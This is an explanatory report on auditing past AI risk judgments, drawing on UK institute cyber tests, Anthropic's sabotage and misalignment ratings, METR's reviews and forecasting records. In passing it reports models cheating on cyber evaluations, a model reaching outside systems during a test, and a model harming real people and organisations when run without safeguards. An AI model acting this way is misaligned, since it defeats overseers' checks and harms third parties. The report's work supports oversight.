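# How AI safety institutes could audit their own past risk judgments

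## What does it mean to audit a past risk judgment?

Auditing a past risk judgment means re-examining an institution's earlier conclusion about a danger, once events have started to provide evidence about it, and asking whether the conclusion was well founded. Some economic institutions have offices that do this with old forecasts and warnings. This report covers judgments about advanced AI systems. Most of these judgments come from the companies that build the systems and from a small group of government bodies, the AI safety institutes.

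### AI safety institutes and what they conclude

An AI safety institute tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks. The UK founded the first one in 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave it the job of testing new AI models as they appear and finding out what they can do. The institute took its present name, the AI Security Institute, in February 2025. The prime minister moved it to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

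Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has since been renamed again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its current tasks, which include voluntary agreements with AI developers and tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological or chemical weapons. ("Super Intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI in general.) In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report that three senior officials would leave for the White House. An international network of such bodies, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, dropped "safety" from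 its name in December 2025, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) reported. These changes matter for auditing old judgments because the body that reached a conclusion in 2024 may now have a different name, minister and staff.

The institutes' daily work is testing AI models. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, who then led the UK institute, reports that it tested 16 models in its first twelve months. Researchers use automated tests to ask a model hundreds of questions. Experts on a particular threat also test it in realistic scenarios. In "human uplift" studies, which resemble clinical trials, ordinary users attempt a potentially harmful task with AI, and researchers measure whether it helps them.

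Such work produces risk judgments. A risk judgment is a recorded conclusion, on which a decision may rest, about how likely or severe a harm is or whether a system has a dangerous ability. Some judgments are that a system lacks an ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside security firm's assessment of an OpenAI model, comes close to such a judgment when it reports that the abilities its testers observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Strictly, this describes what the testers saw, so an auditor would first have to decide whether Irregular also meant that the model could not carry out such attacks.

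Other judgments place a system below a threshold. OpenAI rates its models' cyber abilities on a scale whose top level is Critical. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal. The company rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High rather than Critical. In August 2026 it wrote that it could not rule out Critical for its upcoming Astra model. Of all these wordings, "cannot rule out" is the hardest to prove wrong, because it is compatible with either result.

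Companies also judge that a risk is low. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, publishes such ratings and changed one of them in 2026. The UK institute avoids them. Ilott and Leung say that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses the safety of a particular model. Other judgments project a trend. Around the time of the institute's founding, the UK's cyber agency warned that AI would "almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber-attacks" over two years. The deadline makes this judgment unusually easy to revisit, although the quoted sentence gives no figure for how large an increase would count.

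### What a self-audit is

A self-audit is an institution's organised review of its own past judgments, done once there is evidence about the outcome. People easily confuse it with three other activities, partly because they share some of the same terms. In AI, an "evaluation" normally means a test of a model, but in economic policy it means a review of an institution's work.

Model evaluation before release measures what a system can do or tends to do. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements for this kind of evaluation with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. A self-audit examines the conclusion people drew from the tests. It may well require new tests, such as running today's better methods on an old model to find what the original testers missed, but the new results are then used as evidence about the old judgment.

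An outside audit of present practice checks whether an institution follows its procedures, keeps its records and has the right people sign off. A company could pass every such check and still issue ratings that turn out wrong year after year. Paterson (2016), in *Are central banks different?*, draws a similar distinction within the Bank of England between the internal auditors, who look at governance, controls and risk management, and the evaluation office she directed, which looked at performance.

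An incident investigation starts from something that went wrong and looks for the causes. It usually depends on somebody raising the alarm, and NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. A self-audit can begin without an alarm because it starts from a list of past judgments, which must include those that no incident followed. Few institutions do this unprompted. The psychologists Baron and Hershey remark in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988) that people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well.

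Two institutions outside AI have gone further than most in examining their own records. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) regularly examines the economies of its member countries, which it calls surveillance. In 2011, its Independent Evaluation Office published an evaluation of the IMF's surveillance before the financial crisis of 2007–09. The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, publishes inflation forecasts. Its own Independent Evaluation Office, created in September 2014, published a review of the Bank's forecasting record in 2015.

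### Why the outcome does not settle the matter

Suppose an institute writes that a model cannot do a certain thing, and a week later a user gets the model to do it. The statement was false, but that doesn't show the institute was careless, since it may have tested hard with the best methods then available. It is even harder to judge a probability estimate by one outcome, because an event with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. The decision theorist Ward Edwards, whom Baron and Hershey quote, wrote, "A decision is therefore a bet", and said its quality depends on the stakes and the odds.

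Most people accept that a decision should be judged by what was known when it was made, but then fail to apply the principle. Baron and Hershey gave 20 students short accounts of medical decisions. In one, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of those who have it. The students rated the quality of thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both cases. Across all the matched pairs of cases, the version with the better outcome was rated 0.70 higher on average.

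That sample was small, and the same students saw both versions, so many of them remembered and repeated an earlier answer. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, reran the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of a case. The effect was larger, at roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, and was still 0.64 among participants who had stated that outcomes should not count. Telling reviewers to disregard what happened is therefore unlikely to remove the effect.

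Reasoning and outcome can combine in four ways. All four examples in the table are invented.

| | Harm followed | No harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | An institute tests a model thoroughly, puts the chance of serious misuse within a year at 5%, and publishes its grounds. The misuse happens in the eighth month. | A company pays specialists to attack its safeguards for a month. They fail, it rates the risk low, and the year passes quietly. |
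| **Unsound reasoning** | A company tests a model only in English and concludes that it will not write malware. A gang asks in Portuguese and gets some. | An institute copies last year's "low risk" rating onto a much stronger model without testing it. Nobody happens to try anything. |

The cases in the bottom right-hand cell deserve the most attention from a self-audit, because nothing else will reveal them. They prompt no complaints or investigations, and the institute that copied its rating may take a year without incidents as proof that its method works.

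Baron and Hershey still allow two legitimate uses of outcomes as evidence. First, if a reviewer does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some reason to suspect a bad decision, and a stronger one if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. Reviewers need to rely on this inference less when they have a fuller written record of what people knew and how they reasoned. Second, outcomes across many similar cases help show how likely those outcomes were. An institution that has given a 5% chance to each of forty different harms should expect about two of them to occur. If ten occur, bad luck is a poor explanation unless the ten had a common cause.

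### Hindsight bias

In the heart operation, everyone knew the odds, and the students still marked the physician down. In real cases the reviewer has to reconstruct the odds, which introduces a different error, hindsight bias. This is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) gives the example of a voter who in August 2008 puts Barack Obama's chances of winning the presidency at 60% and after the election is sure the chances had been at least 80%.

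Roese and Vohs separate three forms of hindsight bias. People misremember what they predicted ("I said it would happen"), they come to see the event as inevitable ("it had to happen"), and they believe they could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). A dated written judgment is a good defence against misremembering, but it does much less to prevent the sense of inevitability, which comes from explaining the event. Roese and Vohs write that "the better the story, the greater the hindsight bias". This is awkward for a review, because its readers generally want a coherent story of what went wrong.

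Hindsight bias is widely studied, but its strength is uncertain. Roese and Vohs count more than 800 papers on it. Yet FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts to replicate Baruch Fischhoff's founding 1975 study, of which one succeeded and two failed. The successful attempt, in 2021, tested 890 people and found a medium-sized effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. These replications use a laboratory task in which participants have no stake in the outcome, so they provide little evidence of how large the bias would be among experts reviewing their own institution's warnings. Expertise may not protect against the bias. Of two meta-analyses that Roese and Vohs cite, the earlier linked expertise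 to less hindsight bias, but the later, larger one found no relation.

The remedy considered best supported for hindsight bias is to have reviewers explain how things could have gone otherwise. This takes little enough effort to be worth doing even if the bias turns out to be modest. In one experiment, physicians who knew a patient's final diagnosis had to give a reason why each rival diagnosis might have been correct, and this reduced the bias without removing it. Two or three alternatives work best, because people who struggle to come up with ten tend to take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were never plausible.

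### Learning and accountability

According to Roese and Vohs, later knowledge is useful for present action and future plans, but misleading as a measure of the skill of people who did not have it. A self-audit can therefore draw on everything that has come to light since the judgment if its purpose is to learn what the institution should do differently. If the purpose is accountability, reviewers are judging whether people did their job properly, and in fairness they have to consider only what those people knew or could reasonably have found out.

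*Looking Backward And Forward* (Bernstein et al., 2016) describes how six scientists and a former official met in L'Aquila, Italy, on 31 March 2009, after a series of tremors, and concluded that nobody could predict a major earthquake. Six days later, an earthquake killed about 300 people. In 2012 a court convicted all seven of manslaughter for failing to warn the public and sentenced them to six years in prison. An appeal court later cleared the scientists. Experts who have seen such a case have good reason to write their next assessment so vaguely that no event could contradict it, which would make it of little use to either kind of review.

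Blame can also bias a self-audit in the opposite direction. Roese and Vohs discuss one account in which bystanders to a failure tend to say that they saw it coming, while people who had some control over events tend to say that nobody could have. If so, an institution reviewing itself will underestimate how foreseeable its errors were, and its critics will overestimate it.

Accountability is still necessary. The UK institute does not publish some of its test results because they contain sensitive material, so outsiders have to take part of its work on trust. Paterson argues that a central bank's independence from politicians increases the need for it to answer for its performance, and much the same argument applies to an institute that works partly in secret. She reports that evaluators have long debated whether one office can serve both purposes, and she thinks it depends on whether the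 office suits the culture and incentives of the institution around it. The Bank of England's evaluation office publishes its reports unless there is a public-interest reason to withhold them. It does not review live policy decisions, but the Bank's governing board can ask it to review past ones.

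## Which past AI risk judgments can already be checked against events?

Enough time has passed to check a fair number of AI risk judgments. The best series comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has repeatedly tested how well AI models carry out cyber-attacks since its early days. Company ratings are harder to check than forecasts from tournaments, where participants had to give numbers, because the ratings are mostly in words.

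### The UK institute's cyber estimates

AISI published its first technical results in May 2024. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, the models of early 2024 completed just over 10% of "apprentice-level" cyber tasks, which suit someone with less than a year's experience. By late 2025, models completed 50% of these tasks on average, and AISI had for the first time tested a model that could complete tasks normally requiring ten years' experience.

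The same report estimated how quickly models were improving. AISI rates each task by how long a human expert would need to complete it, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The summary describes this as "doubling roughly every eight months", but the body of the report gives the eight months "as an estimated upper bound". AISI also told readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

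An auditor would have to choose which wording to score. If eight months is an upper bound on the doubling time, any faster pace is consistent with it, so the judgment can hardly fail. If it is a central estimate, it was soon out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, disclosed that the institute's internal estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February. Doubling every eight months means slightly less than a threefold increase each year, and doubling every 4.7 months means slightly less than a sixfold one. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends.

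An official who ignored the caveat and extended the eight-month line would have projected tasks of about two and a half hours by May 2026. By then, GPT-5.5 was solving five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt, and Mythos Preview all six. Each of those tasks would take an expert more than eight hours.

Part of the difference between the two estimates may come from method. The December figures go back to early 2023, whereas the 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024, when "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step, emerged. If progress sped up then, a trend line that starts there will be steeper. Data on the longest tasks were also thin, with only six tasks over eight hours and few human timings for them. But the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any single model, and AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from separate tests of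 software tasks by METR, a research non-profit. A fair auditor would refit both estimates over the same period before calling the first one a miss. AISI's first estimate probably described past progress about right but predicted the next six months poorly.

AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a multi-step attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two of AISI's ranges: a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the corporate attack. By May, a newer version had completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10.

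The institute then built harder ranges. It spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose median run cost $168. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

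This admission is candid, but De Zoete published the expectation after the result, so nobody can score it. Unless someone at AISI wrote down beforehand how long they expected the range to last and how confident they were, an auditor cannot tell whether the institute was wrong by three months or three years.

The result also bears on two judgments from the previous section. OpenAI's refusal in August to rule out a Critical rating for Astra now looks sound, because the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at its November launch and AISI said its own results supported the rating for both models. Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra's observed abilities stopped short of "fully hardened targets" is harder to settle. Zero Energy follows many of the best practices in cyber defence, but nobody was defending it during the tests and a setup error gave the models extra starting access, so Irregular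 could reasonably argue that the network was not fully hardened. AISI also tested what the models can do with their cyber safeguards switched off, which leaves open what a member of the public could get them to do.

AISI has also updated its estimate of how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best closed models. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in cyber ability for open models released between January and September 2025. In July 2026 it tested two newer ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and put the gap at 4 to 7 months. The earlier estimate was not necessarily wrong, because the two estimates cover different models and the gap may have narrowed.

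The US institute has published comparable judgments, some of them jointly with AISI. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed US models. One of its tests gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether the model can build a working attack from it. Anyone with access to the same models and tests could rerun such a comparison, though later events can't overturn it.

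AISI's revisions all moved towards faster progress or a smaller gap. A forecaster who uses evidence well should be surprised about equally often in each direction, so a run of one-sided surprises suggests bias. The evidence for bias here is weak, since a handful of exceptional models could account for most of the revisions. Still, AISI had identified a likely cause. It capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), which it said understates what models can do. In mid-2026 AISI reported that raising such caps changes both the measured ability and how fast the frontier appears to move. At least one error may have had the opposite effect. In July 2026 AISI found cheating by models in all of its cyber evaluations, which could have inflated some of the old scores.

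### Anthropic's ratings

In 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, which roughly means an AI system acting on aims that its developers would reject. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) first put the risk that such actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating. It also rated the risk "very low" for Mythos Preview, but said it was higher than for earlier models. In August the rating became "low".

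Anthropic made the change out of caution, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's claim-by-claim review of the August document. Anthropic's arguments support the conclusion that the risk is very low, but the company rates it "only low due to increased uncertainty". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, identifies the main incident as an AISI test in late July, in which Claude Mythos 5, running with internet access and without its normal safeguards, took harmful action against real people and organisations.

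An auditor can't conclude from the change of label that the February rating was wrong, because the two ratings cover different systems and different risk categories. The newer rating mainly concerns Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 has a chapter titled "Sabotage", which Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 replaces with "Misalignment in high-stakes settings".

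The evidence behind the February rating is easier to check, and it was incomplete. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 accessed third-party systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, the company did not discover this until August, seven months later. Anthropic therefore rated the risk very low in February without having read relevant evidence in its own files.

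The incident might not have changed the rating, since a model that believes it is in a simulation isn't obviously pursuing aims of its own. But it does weaken one kind of support for the rating, the absence of known incidents, which is good evidence only if somebody has looked for them properly. In its review of the Opus 4.6 assessment, METR (2026) agreed with "very low", but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

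Anthropic reopened one of its February judgments, on known kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The company uses classifiers, automated filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, and the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate safety testing, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in any of them, but it still made its February judgment less favourable.

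This case comes closest to a self-audit of any here. Anthropic could establish that the verdict had rested on the false assumption that the filters were running, even though no known harm followed.

### Precautions against biological misuse

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards before they had proof of danger. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, it applied stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High biological capability, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

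*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a later randomized trial that directly tested 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. On its face, this result makes the 2025 precautions look like a false alarm.

There are several reasons to doubt that reading, and the first is statistical. "No significant difference" means that the trial did not detect an effect, and a trial of this size can easily miss one that matters. Suppose, for illustration, that half the participants had AI help, with about 76 people in each group, and that AI doubles the share who finish from 5% to 10%. Roughly four people would finish without AI and eight with it. A trial like that would find no significant difference about four times in five.

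The trial also tested only one kind of help for one kind of person. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a large effect on a related task. Non-experts with AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The two results are compatible because writing good instructions and carrying them out in a lab are different skills. Neither result is strong evidence about trained biologists who need help with one difficult step, or about the models released since.

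Even a trial that proved the models harmless would not show whether the precaution was wise when the companies took it. Suppose a precaution costs *C*, the harm would cost *H*, the chance that the danger is real is *p*, and the precaution would prevent a fraction *r* of the harm. The precaution is worth taking if *p* × *r* × *H* exceeds *C*. With a 2% chance of danger, a precaution that would prevent half the harm, and a harm a thousand times as costly as the precaution, the expected benefit is ten times the cost. Yet in 98 out of 100 such cases the danger turns out not to exist, and the precaution looks needless afterwards. An institution that takes good precautions against rare disasters should therefore expect many apparent false alarms.

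That argument could excuse any precaution, so it needs a limit. The trial is evidence that AI gave novices less practical help than the companies had feared, and it should lower *p*. If larger trials with newer models gave the same result, and the companies kept the same restrictions without reconsidering them, the charge of false alarm would become much stronger. A record of the values of *p* and *C* that each company had in mind in 2025 would be useful evidence for an auditor.

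### Forecasters

Forecasting tournaments produce such a record. In 2022, 169 people took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in a relevant field and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on earlier forecasting questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers had become known.

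Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the outcome that occurred. The first three rows cover standard tests of AI models in competition mathematics, general academic knowledge and reading long texts.

| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
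| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results are far from independent, because the same general progress in language models lies behind all of them, so they are closer to one large misjudgment than four. The superforecasters' figures multiply to about 1 in 32,000, but that would be the joint probability only if the results were independent. Forecasters who underrate AI do not seem to underrate all technology, since they overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

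Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

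Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a more recent set of AI forecasts, covering 18 months, and found the same tendency to underestimate progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the total was already $100 billion in July. Todd, a writer who was more bullish than most, also did badly on one of his own forecasts. He predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

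Both exercises measured progress, which is only one factor in risk. A forecaster can greatly underestimate test scores and still be right that a particular harm is unlikely.

### What events cannot settle

Some judgments are worded too loosely for any outcome to count against them. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview acknowledged that earlier versions had sometimes taken misaligned actions, but Anthropic did not believe this implied a "significantly elevated risk of significantly harmful actions". Anthropic gave no figure for either "significantly", so the company and its critics could both conclude that the same year of events proved them right. Reports that collect expert opinion can be hard to check for a different reason. The interim international report on AI safety that Yoshua Bengio chaired in 2024 set out areas of disagreement as well as findings, and the report does not take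 a side in the passages that record a disagreement.

Even numerical risk ratings are hard to check against events when the event is rare. Suppose "very low" meant a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year and "low" meant 1%. A year without a catastrophe is almost equally likely under both, at 99.9% and 99%. It would take about 330 such years for the record to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. Nobody can validate Anthropic's ratings by waiting that long, and the company will have replaced the rated models well before then.

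A catastrophe that does not happen is also ambiguous, because the warning may have helped prevent it. If no one uses Claude to make a biological weapon, the safeguards may have stopped somebody, or nobody capable may have tried. The eleven months without filters on contractors' traffic provide little evidence about the few people the filters are meant to stop, because the contractors had passed their employers' vetting and had come to do a job.

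One way around the problem might be to trust the long-range judgments of whoever has the best short-range record. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this idea by comparing tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. It includes one on whether artificial general intelligence will exist by then, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

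## Who checks AI risk judgments now, and do the checks look back?

Outsiders now check whether the evidence supports some AI companies' risk judgments, but they seldom return later to see how those judgments held up. Much of the published work comes from METR, the research non-profit whose software tests appeared in the previous section. METR has partly looked back a few times, mainly because some of its reviews came out months after the reports they examined.

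### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic first gave its "very low" rating in the pilot sabotage report of October 2025, which came out with two reviews. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal one, and METR wrote the other. According to Bowman and colleagues, who wrote the report, both reviews endorsed the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. They did not accept every criticism, and they chose to publish before settling the disagreements.

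METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a two-month process in which METR read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, and the evidence Anthropic had used earlier to conclude that Claude Opus 4 fell below one of its danger thresholds. METR also gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that training had not put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report.

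Other answers were harder to check. METR planned to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to see whether their accounts matched, but had done only one interview when it wrote the review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies in that interview. METR could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much it had scaled up training between models.

In its final review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but made three significant criticisms and nine minor ones. An earlier draft had six significant criticisms and 17 minor ones, and Anthropic fixed many of the problems between the two versions. The fixes improved the report, but an auditor who has only the final review will think Anthropic's first attempt was better than it was.

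Two of METR's recommendations to Anthropic would make later auditing easier. METR asked the company to make more predictions about how models would perform, so that surprises would show up. It also said that claims of finding no concerning incidents would be more convincing if the company put more effort into gathering and documenting such incidents.

The second recommendation soon proved relevant. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company discovered, seven months late, that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had got into outside systems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three other incidents on 30 July, but the search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff found these only while assembling material to share with METR, so the error in the company's account came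 to light before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic then ran a much wider search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

By March 2026 METR was publishing its reviews in a way that kept earlier flaws on record. METR published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. It advised readers to use the first review because it covered the report as METR had originally received it. That review is the source of METR's agreement with the "very low" judgment and its reliance on weeks of uneventful public use, both described in the previous section. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

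METR did the same in May with another part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, where Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey about how people used the model, with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had the report, but accepted it because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

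The May review gives a rare published example of a judgment that turned out right but was poorly supported. A check limited to whether Opus 4.6 had caused a catastrophe would have passed the February judgment. METR judged the conclusion separately from the support for it, as a self-audit needs to do. It also drew on non-public material. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, some of this material came from its earlier review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. For that earlier review, METR had seen five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft internal review of the report, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

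In August, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low". In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Their best guess was that "low" was right for July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

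That reasoning limits how long the rating can last. If a system is safe mostly because of what it cannot yet do, the risk has to be judged again for each stronger model, and the previous section showed how quickly models can overcome such limits. The August report's table of contents also lists a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment. Claude may well spot errors in the argument, but its approval is weak evidence that the assessment is right, because a misaligned model would have a reason to approve.

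METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is the review that comes closest to looking back. It was published on 5 November and assesses the models of 15 July, nearly four months earlier. By then METR had done a larger investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with access to extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

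The August report had sounded more definite. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary on METR's findings, Brinsa (2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

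A 2% error in that indicator would be enough to push it past two, so the public wording was much firmer than the measurement justified, though it fairly reported the central estimate. If the true figure turned out to be 2.1, an auditor who had only the public sentence might mark Anthropic wrong, even though the private version had allowed for that possibility.

### What reviewers may see and publish

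Anthropic has given METR quite different terms from one review to the next. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, for example, it worked unpaid, under an agreement that let Anthropic edit the summary. The table compares four of the reviews.

| Review | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication | Age of the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, written and spoken answers | Checked the text under a nondisclosure agreement; made no changes | Current |
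| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one staff interview, ten working days with the model | Could review and edit the text; METR signed off on the result | Current, before release |
| Misalignment rating, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact; METR made minor changes after feedback | About three months |
| Automated R&D, November 2026 | Private risk report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had | Nearly four months |

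A newer arrangement gives outsiders more access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff were getting employee-like access, and compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

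Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies have given it access to models and free usage. It says it will disclose any conflict of interest that it cannot remove.

OpenAI followed in mid-November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay could make a warning about next week's release useless, though it would do little harm to a review of last year's ratings.

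Embedded evaluators are well placed to review past risk judgments, because they can read what staff wrote before anyone knew the outcome. But they may not be able to publish much of the evidence they find. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

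Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly what kind, which is better than silent omission, but they still can't repeat METR's reasoning. A future auditor with only the public text could score the verdict but not the quality of the argument, so METR or Anthropic would have to keep the full version and let the auditor read it.

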